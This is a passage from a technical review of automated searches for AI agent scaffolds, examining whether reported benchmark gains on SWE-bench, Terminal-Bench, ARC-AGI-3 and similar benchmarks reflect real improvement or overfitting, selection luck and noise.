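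AFlow's reported improvements of 5.7% over hand-written designs and 19.5% over Meta Agent Search are both relative. The first is a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Even with a clean test set, a baseline can do badly when other researchers run it. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2% in AFlow's comparison, below the 72.8% for a single plain call to the model, although it beat all seven hand-written designs in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves for that comparison, with a newer base model and partly different benchmarks.

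Both systems answer short questions, which are plentiful and easy to grade, so it is practical to set most of them aside for testing. An attempt at a software task can take an hour, and all four systems that moved on to software tasks got their main scores on tasks that had guided the search.

### Self-improving agents on their own search tasks

SICA's score on its SWE-bench subset rose from 17% to 53% in 14 rounds, which is far too much to be luck alone. But the first version was weak, and scores on the other benchmarks improved much less or not at all. File editing rose from 82% to 94% and LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems) from 65% to 67%, while code navigation fell from 35% to 34%. In round 9, the agent built a tool that finds definitions by parsing Python code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* suggests that this may have exploited the fact that the benchmarks are mostly in Python.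 The tool would also help on new tasks from the same benchmarks, so only a test on a project in another language would show its limits.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on 200 tasks. *Darwin Godel Machine* compares this result with OpenHands, the best open-source entry that the SWE-bench team had been able to reproduce by April 2025, which solved 51.0% of the same tasks. So even on the tasks that guided the search, the discovered scaffold only roughly matched a hand-built one.

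Part of the search ran on 50 tasks. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), which reuses this set, 25 of them come from Django and 25 from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. In the full SWE-bench Verified, 44 of the 500 tasks come from Sphinx. An edit that helps on Sphinx tasks therefore raises the score almost six times as much on this set as on the full benchmark, and an edit that breaks tasks from the other ten repositories doesn't lower the score on this set at all.

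The other baseline was Aider, a hand-built agent, on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. Aider's developers had tested it on Polyglot for over a year, so they had seen the test tasks too. Polyglot's leaderboard lets an agent look at the test results once and try again. The Darwin Gödel Machine never shows the agent those results during an attempt, which is more realistic, but its search still uses the scores afterwards.

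### Meta-Harness with separate test sets

In the text-classification experiment, a model gets labelled examples one at a time and can store them before the test. It has to predict criminal charges from case descriptions in one dataset, diseases from symptoms in another, and the starting materials for a chemical product in the third. Lee and colleagues generated 40 candidates, chose among them by search score, and used the test examples only at the end. The winner scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a hand-designed scaffold that collects lessons in its memory. Most of the lead comes from the legal dataset (45% against 29%), while ACE was 2 points ahead on the chemical one.

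The best search score was 56.7%, about 8 points above the winner's test score of 48.6%, which is free of selection luck. Luck may explain part of the difference, since the classification searches used only 50 to 100 examples, but the test examples may also be harder.

In the mathematics experiment, the scaffold searches more than 500,000 solved problems and puts a few of them into the prompt. Lee and colleagues removed exact and near copies of the search and test problems from the collection. They report using 250 search problems, although they give the number as 88 in their practical advice. They chose one of 109 candidates by its score on the search problems with the base model GPT-OSS-20B. On 200 new problems, the chosen scaffold scored 4.7 points higher than no retrieval, averaged over five models.

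The abstract calls these "five held-out models", but GPT-OSS-20B is one of the five, and the text correctly says that only four were new. Excluding GPT-OSS-20B raises the discovered scaffold's average gain over no retrieval to about 5.1 points. It also changes the comparison with the strongest baseline, which retrieves the five solved problems closest in meaning. The scaffold beats that baseline by 0.7 points on average across all five models, but its lead on GPT-OSS-20B is 3.9 points, so the two are practically equal on the four new models. The scaffold still improved on no retrieval with every model, while the baseline did slightly worse than no retrieval on two.

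### Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA and used the same 89 tasks as the final evaluation. With Opus 4.6, the discovered scaffold scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, against 35.5% for an agent called Goose. These leads are about one and a half tasks and two tasks. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, and with five rollouts per task, the difference between two equally good scaffolds has a standard deviation of 2 points from chance alone, so neither lead would be convincing even if the search had used different tasks.

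The main change is about 80 lines of code that run a command before the model's first turn and add its output to the prompt. The command lists the working directory, the contents of `/app`, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. This saves the two to four turns that agents usually spend finding this information. The new scaffold did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks. Those seven tasks need unusual software such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries.

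Lee and colleagues published part of the search log. The first six candidates changed the prompt, the check before finishing, or the way the scaffold handles terminal output, and all six scored below Terminus-KIRA. In round 7, the optimizer added information and left everything else unchanged, which produced the winning candidate. Its round 10 notes mention a separate, earlier search in which telling the agent not to clean up its service files added 18 points. The final score therefore followed more attempts on these tasks than the ten rounds in this log.

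### Is it acceptable to search and test on the same tasks?

Lee and colleagues state that they tuned and tested their scaffold on the same 89 tasks. One reason they give is that the experiment is a discovery problem, where the goal is to find a configuration that scores higher on a hard and publicly contested benchmark. This reasoning fits searches whose result is valuable in itself, such as a denser packing of spheres, which doesn't have to work on any other problem and whose density anyone can check exactly. A scaffold, by contrast, is useful only if it works on tasks other than these 89, which already come with solutions, and even its score on these varies from run to run. Lee and colleagues accept that their scaffold is specialized to this benchmark, and add that completing long tasks without help is a core capability. That is a good reason to care about V, the average over all tasks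 of this kind, but the experiment doesn't measure V.

They also point out that human teams do the same, as the accounts from ForgeCode and Warp show. This makes comparisons with those teams fairer, but not the comparison with Claude Code, which Anthropic built for general use. The comparison with Terminus-KIRA is also slightly uneven, because the search started from that scaffold and added its own tuning to whatever tuning the developers had already done.

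The argument that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split is stronger. With half the tasks, the luck in a single-rollout score would rise from 3.1 to 4.4 points in the earlier example. The winning scaffold helped on 7 tasks, and a random half of the benchmark would contain only three or four of them. The benchmark's small size is therefore a reason to search on all 89 tasks, but it also makes the final score less reliable. A search can work with fewer tasks, as the hypothesis-tree search did with 36 of these 89. Lee and colleagues could also have searched on all 89 and then tested on another benchmark, much as they tried their text classifier on nine new datasets.

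The search may not have used all 89 tasks. In the log, Terminus-KIRA scores 64.4%, 10 points below its leaderboard score, and three candidates score 58.9%, 57.8% and 63.3%. All four figures correspond to whole numbers of successes in 90 trials. Running all 89 tasks the same number of times, from one to five, could not produce all four. The search may have run only the 30 hard tasks, three times each. If so, Lee and colleagues already had a split, and a separate score on the tasks the search didn't use would be more informative than the total.

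Finally, they read the discovered scaffolds and searched them for text from particular tasks. Such an audit can miss a lot, as the kernel study showed. The edit itself is better evidence, because a list of installed software should help an agent in any unfamiliar environment. The only trace of the benchmark is `/app`, a directory where Terminal-Bench tasks often keep their files, and if the command fails, the agent continues without the list. The idea will probably work elsewhere, but we can't tell how much it will help from a lead of 1.7 points on the search tasks.

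### A search that reads the leaderboard

Lin and colleagues used all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in the same way. With GPT-5.4, their scaffold's score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The best hand-built scaffold in their comparison, Codex, scored 71.9%. They allowed an hour for every task, which is against the leaderboard's rules, so the 77.0% isn't comparable with leaderboard entries.

The 77.0% corresponds to 137 successes in 178 trials, or two trials per task, as in the search. It may therefore be the same score that was used to select this version, in which case it includes selection luck. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 3.4 points too high, which is almost half of the 7.3-point gain. The versions weren't all equally good, so the actual inflation is probably smaller.

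Lin and colleagues started the search from a scaffold with a single tool because, if the seed had already been fitted to the benchmark, nobody could tell whether a gain came from the search or from the seed. But their system's explore agent, which runs once alongside the first round, lets in benchmark-specific knowledge. One half reads the source code of the agent framework and writes a manual for the optimizer. The other half researches the web, using a prompt that includes the aim of maximizing scores on Terminal-Bench.

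This second agent first reads the pages it is given, then runs 15 to 20 searches on topics such as the current leaderboard and ways to handle the benchmark's time limits. For each leading team, it has to record the exact system prompt, tool definitions and settings, and how many points each technique added. It ends by recommending ten changes and listing the files to edit for each. The optimizer receives all this as a document of 400 to 800 lines, which it can revise or delete from the second round on.

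Human teams borrow ideas in much the same way when they read a winner's blog post. But some of the 7.3 points may come from tuning that other engineers had already done on these 89 tasks. The optimizer's instructions forbid task-specific logic, but they would still allow a reasoning limit that another team had fitted to the benchmark as a whole. Lin and colleagues tested four parts of the final scaffold separately: memory, tools, system prompt, and the code that runs between the model and its tools. These tests don't isolate the effect of the web research, because the optimizer could have used borrowed ideas in any of the four parts.

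*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* therefore switched the explore agent off, so that any gain would come from the search's own feedback. Switching it off matters even more when researchers hold tasks out, because the published techniques come from teams that could read their failures on all 89 tasks. A search limited to half of the tasks would still use techniques from teams that had tuned on the other half, and the held-out score would be too high.

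Without the explore agent, and again with the same tasks for search and test, GPT-5.4 improved from 75.9% to 78.6%, a gain of 2.7 points compared with 7.3 in the original experiment. The lack of web research may not explain the smaller gain, since this search was also shorter, used one rollout per task instead of two, and ran on the repaired version 2.1.

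## Held-out tasks from the same benchmark

How much a held-out test can show depends on which tasks the researchers set aside. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those used to build it. They sorted 33 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had suitable held-out tasks or a plan to add them.

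| What the agent is for | What to hold out | Example | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from one fixed source | More tasks from that source | Other problems from the same set of school maths problems | 1 of 2 |
| One kind of task, even if conditions change | Tasks from changed conditions | For SWE-bench, issues from repositories not written in Python | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain | Kinds of task that the search never saw | For WebArena, booking a train on an unfamiliar website | 3 of 18 |
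| Any domain | Whole domains | Controlling a robot, for an agent tuned on websites | 0 of 3 |

Some benchmarks also test agents on unfamiliar websites. WebShop evaluates its agents on amazon.com as well as in its simulated online shop, and Mind2Web reserves two whole categories of website for testing.

A random split of Terminal-Bench meets only the standard in the first row. The held-out tasks have the same style of grading and the same kind of container as the search tasks, so a scaffold fitted to either keeps its advantage on them, just as the LiveMath shortcut kept working on held-out questions. Splitting ARC-AGI-3 by game is stricter because each game has its own rules and goal, although all the games share a grid format and a scoring formula.

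### What the optimizer may see

Held-out tasks also have to stay hidden while the search runs. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, enforce this in software, so they don't have to trust the optimizer to follow instructions. Their benchmark measures how good language models are at improving scaffolds. The optimizer is a language model working through a coding agent such as Claude Code. It gets a seed scaffold with a fixed base model and has to submit one improved version. What it sees depends on which part of the benchmark a task belongs to, an arrangement called graded disclosure:

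- On the development tasks (20%), it sees the inputs, the result of each task and the full traces.
- On the validation tasks (40%), it sees only an average score.
- On the test tasks (40%), it sees nothing. A separate server runs the submitted scaffold on them after the search has ended.

The traces, from which an optimizer can copy facts about particular tasks, therefore come from only a fifth of the benchmark.

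The validation tasks are less well protected than the test tasks. The optimizer can request the average result over any subset of them, so if a subset can be a single task, it could learn each task's result. This doesn't seem to have happened much, since the median optimizer made only 8 of its 200 allowed requests. The limit on task runs was tighter, since an optimizer can go through the development and validation tasks only four times each, and the median optimizer used 82% of that allowance.

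### Gains from weak seed scaffolds

Ursekar and colleagues measure success by normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement over the seed that the submitted scaffold achieves on the test tasks:

g = [S(submitted) − S(seed)] / [1 − S(seed)]

S is the score between 0 and 1, averaged over three rollouts per task. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about a collection of documents, the seed scores 0.341, so a gain g of 0.63 means a final score of 0.341 + 0.63 × 0.659, or about 0.76. If the submitted scaffold scores lower than the seed, g is negative.

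They scored the same scaffolds twice, used the median difference to set a resolution band for each benchmark, and treat any smaller difference as unresolved. That is a low bar, because about half of repeat measurements of an unchanged scaffold should differ by more than the median. The band also reflects only chance variation in the rollouts, not in which tasks the test set contains.

The study comprises 111 searches. In the main experiment, five models worked both in their own company's coding agent and in the open-source agent OpenCode, with two searches per combination. These are the average gains with OpenCode:

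| Optimizer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| *Resolution band* | ±0.045 | ±0.066 | ±0.054 | ±0.035 |
| *Seed score* | 34.1% | 46.2% | 24.1% | 0% |
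| *Test tasks* | 99 | 66 | 36 | 66 |

BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions over a fixed set of documents, and GAIA of questions for a general assistant.

Of the 20 gains, 18 exceed the band, so most of these searches found changes that work on tasks the optimizer never saw. Switching the model changed the gain by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.079 for switching the coding agent. Companies' own agents had no consistent advantage over OpenCode, doing better in 9 of 20 comparisons and worse in 11.

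The seeds were deliberately weak, however. The GAIA seed doesn't work at all, so any functioning agent counts as a gain. On Terminal-Bench, the best average gain brings the score to about 46%, while OpenCode, run unmodified with the same base model, solves 61% of the same test tasks. The results show that optimizers can repair a poor scaffold in ways that carry over to new tasks, but they are weaker evidence that optimizers can improve a good one.

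In most runs, the submitted scaffold scored lower on the test tasks than the best validation score seen during the search. Ursekar and colleagues don't give an average difference and note that the two sets of tasks may simply differ in difficulty. Still, the best validation score should be somewhat too high. Terminal-Bench has 36 validation tasks here, and four passes are enough to score four candidates once each. If a third of the tasks are coin flips, as in the earlier example, the highest-scoring of four equally good candidates would score about 5 points too high.

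Only 7 of the 111 optimizer runs requested detailed traces, and optimizers that spent more of their time reading evaluation output tended to achieve smaller gains. The short summaries of each task may already have been enough to find the main faults of a simple seed, so this doesn't prove that reading traces is useless. Optimizers that tried changing more parts of the scaffold did better on all four benchmarks, but they also made more edits overall, so it is unclear whether the breadth itself helped.

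### A null result with 34 test tasks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 test tasks. The search used the system of Lin and colleagues without its web research. For each of three base models, the system revised the scaffold on the 45 tasks with access to test results, and the version with the best validation score went on to the final test. The scores are averages of two runs:

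| Base model | Seed scaffold | Discovered scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

Each scaffold makes 68 attempts (34 tasks, two runs each), so one success changes the score by about 1.5 points. The two changes in the table therefore correspond to about one more success and one fewer.

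Under the assumptions used earlier for the sample-size formula, this experiment would reliably detect a difference across the whole domain only if it were at least 21 points for a single model. For the average over the three models, the difference would have to be about 12 points if their results are independent, and more if the three searches found similar edits that suit the same tasks. Even when testing only whether the new scaffolds are better on these 34 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed an average gain of less than 8 points. A 95% interval for the average gain across the domain would run from about −8 to +8 points.

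Earlier we saw leads of 1 to 7 points on leaderboards and in published searches. This experiment can't rule out that gains of that size carry over to new tasks.

The choice among versions was also very noisy. With ten validation tasks and one rollout each, randomness in the rollouts alone gives the validation score a standard deviation of about 9 points under the same assumptions. If one version was 3 points better than the others, selecting by validation score would often have picked a different one.

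The paper concludes that the system is prone to severe overfitting, and contrasts the flat held-out result with the gains when the same tasks were used for search and test. But those gains were small too. On all 89 tasks, the discovered scaffolds improved on the seed by 3.1, 2.7 and 0.5 points, or 2.1 on average, while the unchanged seed's own score with GPT-5.4 mini differed by 2.5 points between two of the paper's experiments (59.4% and 56.9%). Since the scaffolds hardly improved even on the search tasks, a search that found little of use explains the results at least as well as overfitting does.

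The paper suggests reasons there might be little to find. A shell and a basic prompt may already be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the base model. The search was also short, with a budget of five rounds and one rollout per task in each round.

### Twenty-seven scaffolds for unfamiliar games

Lehmann and Vahdati let language models write their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and then improve them. A model starts with documentation and a client for calling itself during play, but no existing solver. It uses OpenCode to build a first scaffold, which only has to run and interact with two games to qualify. The scaffold then plays five development games. The model receives its code with the traces, scores and costs, and may revise any of it or leave it unchanged. The process ends after a second round of play and revision.

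They did this for seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Three attempts per setting produced 27 lineages, each with a first version and two revisions. Every version played the five development games and 20 held-out games that were not used to build, revise or choose it. Scores run from 0 to 100. An unsolved level earns nothing, a level solved with twice as many actions as the human baseline earns a quarter of the credit, and later levels count more.

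Their measure of overfitting is the adaptation gap, here the gain on the development games minus the gain on the held-out games:

| | Gain on 5 development games | Gain on 20 held-out games | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First revision | 5.46 | 1.33 | 4.13 |
| Second revision | 2.96 | 1.47 | 1.49 |
| Both together | 8.42 | 2.80 | 5.62 |

The 95% interval for the held-out gain is −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have done nothing on average or helped a good deal. Fifteen lineages improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse. The interval for the gap is 1.78 to 9.77, which excludes zero.

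Selection luck can't explain this gap, because the second revision was counted regardless of its score. The remaining explanation is that the revisions suited the development games better than the other games.

Part of that gap could still come from which games were in each group. The intervals come from resampling the lineages and treat the games as fixed, but the changes in score varied widely between games. On one held-out game the average score rose by 20.4 points, and on another it fell by 15.0. If we treat the 25 games as a random sample and apply a t-test to their average changes, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about 14% of the time without any overfitting. Without one development game that gained 18.8 points, the gap shrinks to 3.0. The development games may also have been easier to improve on, although the two groups had similar scores before the revisions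 (26.1 and 24.5).

Three of the nine settings used models that scored close to zero on most games throughout, which pulls both gains towards zero. Without these settings, the held-out gain is 4.8 points and the gap is 8.5, but the interval for the held-out gain still includes zero.

### Large changes and noise

The average combines very different outcomes from the same procedure. With GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, one lineage gained 33.2 points on the held-out games, while the other two lost 15.2 and 10.7.

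In the successful lineage, the traces showed that three development games had ended because the scaffold allowed only 100 decisions. The model raised this limit to 120, gave the scaffold a memory of completed levels, and improved its descriptions of objects and animations. The held-out score rose from 29.2 to 53.6 with that revision, at almost the same cost per game. The model made these changes together, so nobody knows which helped, but none is specific to a particular game.

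In another lineage, with Sol at a higher effort setting, the held-out score instead fell from 44.0 to 22.0 over the two revisions, while the cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18. The instructions had asked for high scores at low cost, and the model cut too much. Its first revision replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls and a short notebook. The development score also fell, from 37.1 to 31.7, so there was no development gain to carry over to the held-out games.

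Each version played every game only once, so it is unclear how much of this is noise. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one scaffold ten times and found a standard deviation of 4.0 points. This scaffold was the second revision from the lineage with the 33.2-point gain. Its original result of 53.6 was the second highest of the ten and 5 points above the mean of the ten. They picked this scaffold after seeing the results, so the noise may be different for others.

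They also reran the first and last versions of three lineages, three times each:

| Lineage | Original change | Average change in three reruns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | +33.2 | +30.8 | 10.0 to 51.7 |
| Large loss | −15.2 | −16.6 | −28.2 to −5.0 |
| Little change | −2.3 | −1.2 | −9.6 to 7.3 |

The largest gain and the loss were real on these games, but a change of 2 or 3 points in a single lineage can't be distinguished from noise.

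More reruns wouldn't make the average much more precise, because the lineages differ so much. With 27 lineages, the study can reliably detect an average change of about 6.5 points. Detecting a 3-point change would take about 126 lineages and cost roughly $85,000 at the study's prices. The original experiment cost at least $18,129.

### Keeping the best version

The models could have left a scaffold unchanged, but each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore asked what would have happened if someone had kept the version with the highest development score from each lineage.

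This rule keeps the first version in 9 lineages, the first revision in 6 and the second in 12. The average held-out gain rises from 2.80 to 4.53 points (95% interval 0.81 to 8.68), and the number of lineages that end worse than they started falls from 12 to 5. Development scores overstate the gains but are still useful for choosing between versions.

However, the rule is post hoc. It first appears in the project's records on 3 September 2026, and the held-out scores for 24 of the 27 lineages were tabulated on 31 August. Trying several rules after seeing the results and reporting the best one inflates its advantage, just as picking the winning scaffold inflates its score. This is a mild concern, because the records contain no sign of other rules based on development scores and most search systems keep the top scorer anyway. A proper test still needs new lineages, because the three that came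 later used GPT-6 Astra and already scored 94 on average after the second revision, which left little room for the rule to help.

The advantage over always using the second revision is also less certain than the gain over the first version. It is 1.72 points when all five development games are used to choose the version, and falls to between 1.15 and 1.36 when any one game is left out. The models had still seen feedback from the omitted game while revising, so this tests only the choice between versions.

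### Updates that break the agent

A scaffold can also do worse on held-out tasks because an edit broke it. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, tracked the search system of Lin and colleagues through up to 40 updates. They drew 80 search tasks, 35 validation tasks and 55 test tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The system went through the search tasks five times and updated the scaffold after each batch. One run for each batch size gave these results:

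| Tasks per update | Completed updates | Change on validation tasks | Change on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 of 40 | −14.3 | −14.5 |
| 20 | 20 of 20 | +17.1 | +9.1 |
| 40 | 10 of 10 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| 80 | 5 of 5 | −17.1 | −16.4 |

In the first run, 39 of 40 updates completed while test success fell by 14.5 points. An update counted as completed if it ran, and the system kept edits without requiring a better validation score, so the drop does not by itself indicate extreme overfitting. The validation score fell by almost the same amount, so checking it would have revealed the problem. Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to technical errors that build up over many small edits. By the last update, a configuration mismatch kept all ten tasks in the batch from starting.

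The most successful run would also have been reported as a collapse if it had ended one pass earlier. After the fourth pass, its scaffold solved only 6 of the 80 search tasks, and 66 attempts ended in errors because the scaffold produced messages in the wrong format. The last pass fixed this, and the final version solved 43 tasks, compared with 34 for the seed. It solved 13 tasks that the seed had failed and failed 4 that the seed had solved.

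Zheng and colleagues also measured how much a validation score can overstate a gain. From each of three search methods, they took the version with the best validation score. Two of these versions gained 17.1 points on validation but only 9.1 and 3.6 on the test. The third gained 2.9 points on validation and 3.6 on the test. When several versions are compared on 35 tasks, luck can easily affect which one scores best.

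They also tested on a stricter hold-out of 80 computer science and engineering questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The search had used only mathematics and physics questions from that benchmark. Scores changed by +6.3, −2.5 and +2.5 points. The method that lost 2.5 points was one of the two that had gained 17.1 points on validation.

Each method had only one search and one attempt at each test task, so these results are uncertain too. The gain of 9.1 points is five tasks out of 55. Under the earlier coin-flip assumptions, two equally good scaffolds would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time.

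### Overfitting or no improvement?

When a discovered scaffold does no better than its seed on held-out tasks, its score on the search tasks helps to explain why. If the search mostly found tricks for its own tasks, that score should rise anyway. If it found nothing useful, neither score should change much. Three of the studies give gains for both:

| Study | Gain on search tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
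|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* | 2.1 (separate search on all 89 tasks) | 0.0 |
| Lehmann and Vahdati | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 20 tasks per update | 11.3 | 9.1 |

The first row looks more like a search that found little than like overfitting, though with so few tasks it could be both. The second row is better evidence of overfitting, though the reservation about the choice of games applies. In the third row, most of the gain carried over, but the result is the best of four runs. The clearest case of overfitting is still the set of benchmark tasks in *AgentSWE*, where little of the gain carried over and the code often contained specialized changes.

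Two of the studies seem to contradict each other on Terminal-Bench. Ursekar and colleagues found an average normalized gain of 0.13 across all ten combinations of model and coding agent, or about 10 percentage points on 36 test tasks. The other study found an average gain of zero on 34 test tasks.

The starting points probably explain much of this. The seed in the first study solved 24% of the tasks, far below what ordinary scaffolds achieve with the same base model, so it had obvious faults to repair. The seed in the second study was also very simple, but the base models solved an average of 63% of the test tasks with it. The optimizers also differed: in the first study, separate models, including Claude Opus 5, revised the scaffold for a base model called Grok Build, while in the second, each model revised its own. The second study could also have missed a gain of several points, so the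 true difference between the two may be smaller than it looks.

The average gain on ARC-AGI-3 was small even though there was plenty of room for improvement. With Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, hand-built scaffolds reach 100 on the public games, while the self-revised ones average 40 on the held-out games. The comparison isn't fair, because the developers of the hand-built scaffolds could use all of the public games, but it does show that much better scaffolds exist.

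An average near zero can also come from real gains and real losses that cancel out. The reruns on ARC-AGI-3 confirmed one gain and one loss, and a developer who can tell them apart can keep the gain and reject the loss. Ursekar and colleagues' optimizers probably benefited from being able to compare versions and submit any of them, including the seed they started from. In each of seven combinations of model, coding agent and benchmark, the optimizer submitted the seed unchanged in at least one run.

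## Transfer to a different benchmark

A scaffold can do well on held-out tasks from the benchmark it was tuned on and still depend on features that all its tasks share, such as Terminal-Bench's checking scripts and time limits or SWE-bench's Python code. Testing the scaffold on a second benchmark with different repositories, tests and limits can reveal that dependence.

To test transfer, researchers freeze the scaffold and run both it and its seed on a benchmark not used in the search. The difference between the two scores is the cross-benchmark transfer. Using several benchmarks can also make rankings more reliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 30,859 rollouts and estimated that, for the same total number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine, on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate is for ranking models on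 a wide range of work, so it may not hold for scaffolds.

### How far apart are two benchmarks?

Transfer between very similar benchmarks is weak evidence against overfitting. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified draw on the same 12 repositories and grade patches in the same way, so a scaffold fitted to the habits of Django's developers on one would keep its advantage on the other.

One way to measure the distance is to sort the tasks of both benchmarks into categories and compare the shares. If p_S(z) and p_T(z) are the shares of category z in the two sets, the total variation distance is

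D(S, T) = ½ · Σ |p_S(z) − p_T(z)|

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no category in common. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) applied it to a search set of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and to two test benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE v1.1. DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 long software tasks from 91 repositories, none of which appears in the search set.

| Purpose of the software | Search set | DeepSWE v1.1 | Gap between these two | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
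|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 11.0% | 67.3% | 56.3 | 22.5% |
| Workflows within a product | 59.0% | 2.7% | 56.3 | 1.1% |
| Processing data or content | 3.0% | 13.3% | 10.3 | 19.1% |
| Security, including cryptography | 11.0% | 1.8% | 9.2 | 10.1% |
| Running systems and services | 15.0% | 10.6% | 4.4 | 12.4% |
| Scientific computing and machine learning | 1.0% | 4.4% | 3.4 | 34.8% |

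The gaps between the search set and DeepSWE add up to 139.9 points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.70. The distance for Terminal-Bench is 0.61. Random splits within a single benchmark gave average distances of only 0.13 for DeepSWE and 0.18 for Terminal-Bench, which come from chance differences between small samples.

The result depends on the categories, however. When Xia and colleagues sorted the tasks by the kind of change requested, such as a repair or an extension, the distance was 0.47 to DeepSWE and 0.92 to Terminal-Bench. Neither way of sorting accounts for how a benchmark grades its tasks. SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE both give the agent a repository and run tests on its changes, so a trick that relies on this format could still work on DeepSWE despite a distance of 0.70.

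### Advice with a trigger

TransHarness is a search system designed for transfer. The agent first attempts each of the 100 search tasks three times. If it solved a task in one attempt and failed in another, an optimizer compares the two traces, identifies the decision that made the difference, and writes an intervention. Each intervention consists of a place in the scaffold, a trigger and a piece of guidance. The trigger is code that checks for a condition during the run, and when the condition holds, the scaffold shows the guidance to the model.

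The guidance mostly tells the model what to check and leaves the correction to the model. One intervention for Qwen Code, a coding scaffold from the developers of the Qwen models, is triggered when a tool's output is cut off. It advises the model to page through the rest before deciding that something is missing. ForgeCode's engineers made almost the same fix by hand for GPT-5.4.

A reviewer, also a language model, then looks for advice that is too broad. In one draft, the advice was to run the existing tests and fix any failures. But in the successful attempt, the agent had rightly not fixed an unrelated failure, so the reviewer limited the advice to failures caused by the agent's change.

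Two filters then screen the interventions, and neither needs new rollouts. The first replays each trigger on recorded pairs of attempts at other tasks. It rejects an intervention that fires in both attempts for 90% or more of the pairs, or that singles out successful attempts more often than failed ones. In the second, a model checks that the diagnosis fits the traces, and that the guidance doesn't give away the source task's solution and calls for a correction only when a check has failed or the code conflicts with a stated requirement.

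In the main comparison, Xia and colleagues ran TransHarness and three other search systems on the same traces. Two of these, Self-Harness and RRSI, have stricter rules for accepting edits. The base model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the seed was mini-SWE-agent. Each final scaffold then made three attempts at each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, or 339 in total:

| Scaffold | Score | Recovered | Broken | Regression rate ÷ recovery rate | New runs during search |
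|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 73.2% | | | | |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 43 | 57 | 0.49 | 200 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 45 | 44 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 39 | 38 | 0.36 | 40 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 44 | 33 | 0.28 | 0 |

"Recovered" counts attempts that the seed failed and the new scaffold solved, and "broken" counts the reverse.

### Why good seeds are hard to improve

Let p₀ be the seed's success rate. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of the seed's failures that the new scaffold solves, and q the regression rate, the share of the seed's successes that it fails. The new scaffold keeps p₀(1 − q) of the old successes and adds (1 − p₀)r. Subtracting p₀ from the sum gives

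gain = (1 − p₀) · r − p₀ · q

which is positive only if q/r < (1 − p₀)/p₀.

With a seed at 73.2%, the score rises only if the regression rate stays below 0.268/0.732, or about 0.37, times the recovery rate. TransHarness recovered 44 of the seed's 91 failures (48%) and broke 33 of its 248 successes (13%), so its regression rate was 0.28 times its recovery rate. Meta-Harness recovered almost as many failures but broke 57 successes, and its score fell.

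The limit is 4 for a seed that solves 20% of the tasks but only 0.11 for one that solves 90%, so an edit with the same r and q can improve a crude scaffold and harm a good one. This is a reason to be careful with transfer results from very weak seeds.

The counts are also very noisy, because Xia and colleagues paired the attempts by task and run number, and even two runs of an unchanged scaffold would disagree on some tasks. If a third of the tasks are coin flips, as in the earlier example, rerunning the seed scaffold would produce about 28 apparent recoveries and 28 apparent regressions. The net gain doesn't depend on the pairing, but the explanation that TransHarness wins by causing fewer regressions rests on its count of 33, compared with 38 and 44 for its closest rivals.

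### Did TransHarness really do better?

The 95% interval for its 3.2-point gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8. In the three runs, it solved 7, 4 and 0 more tasks than the seed. The loss for Meta-Harness is also uncertain. If the attempts were independent, a split at least as uneven as 43 to 57 would arise by chance about 19% of the time.

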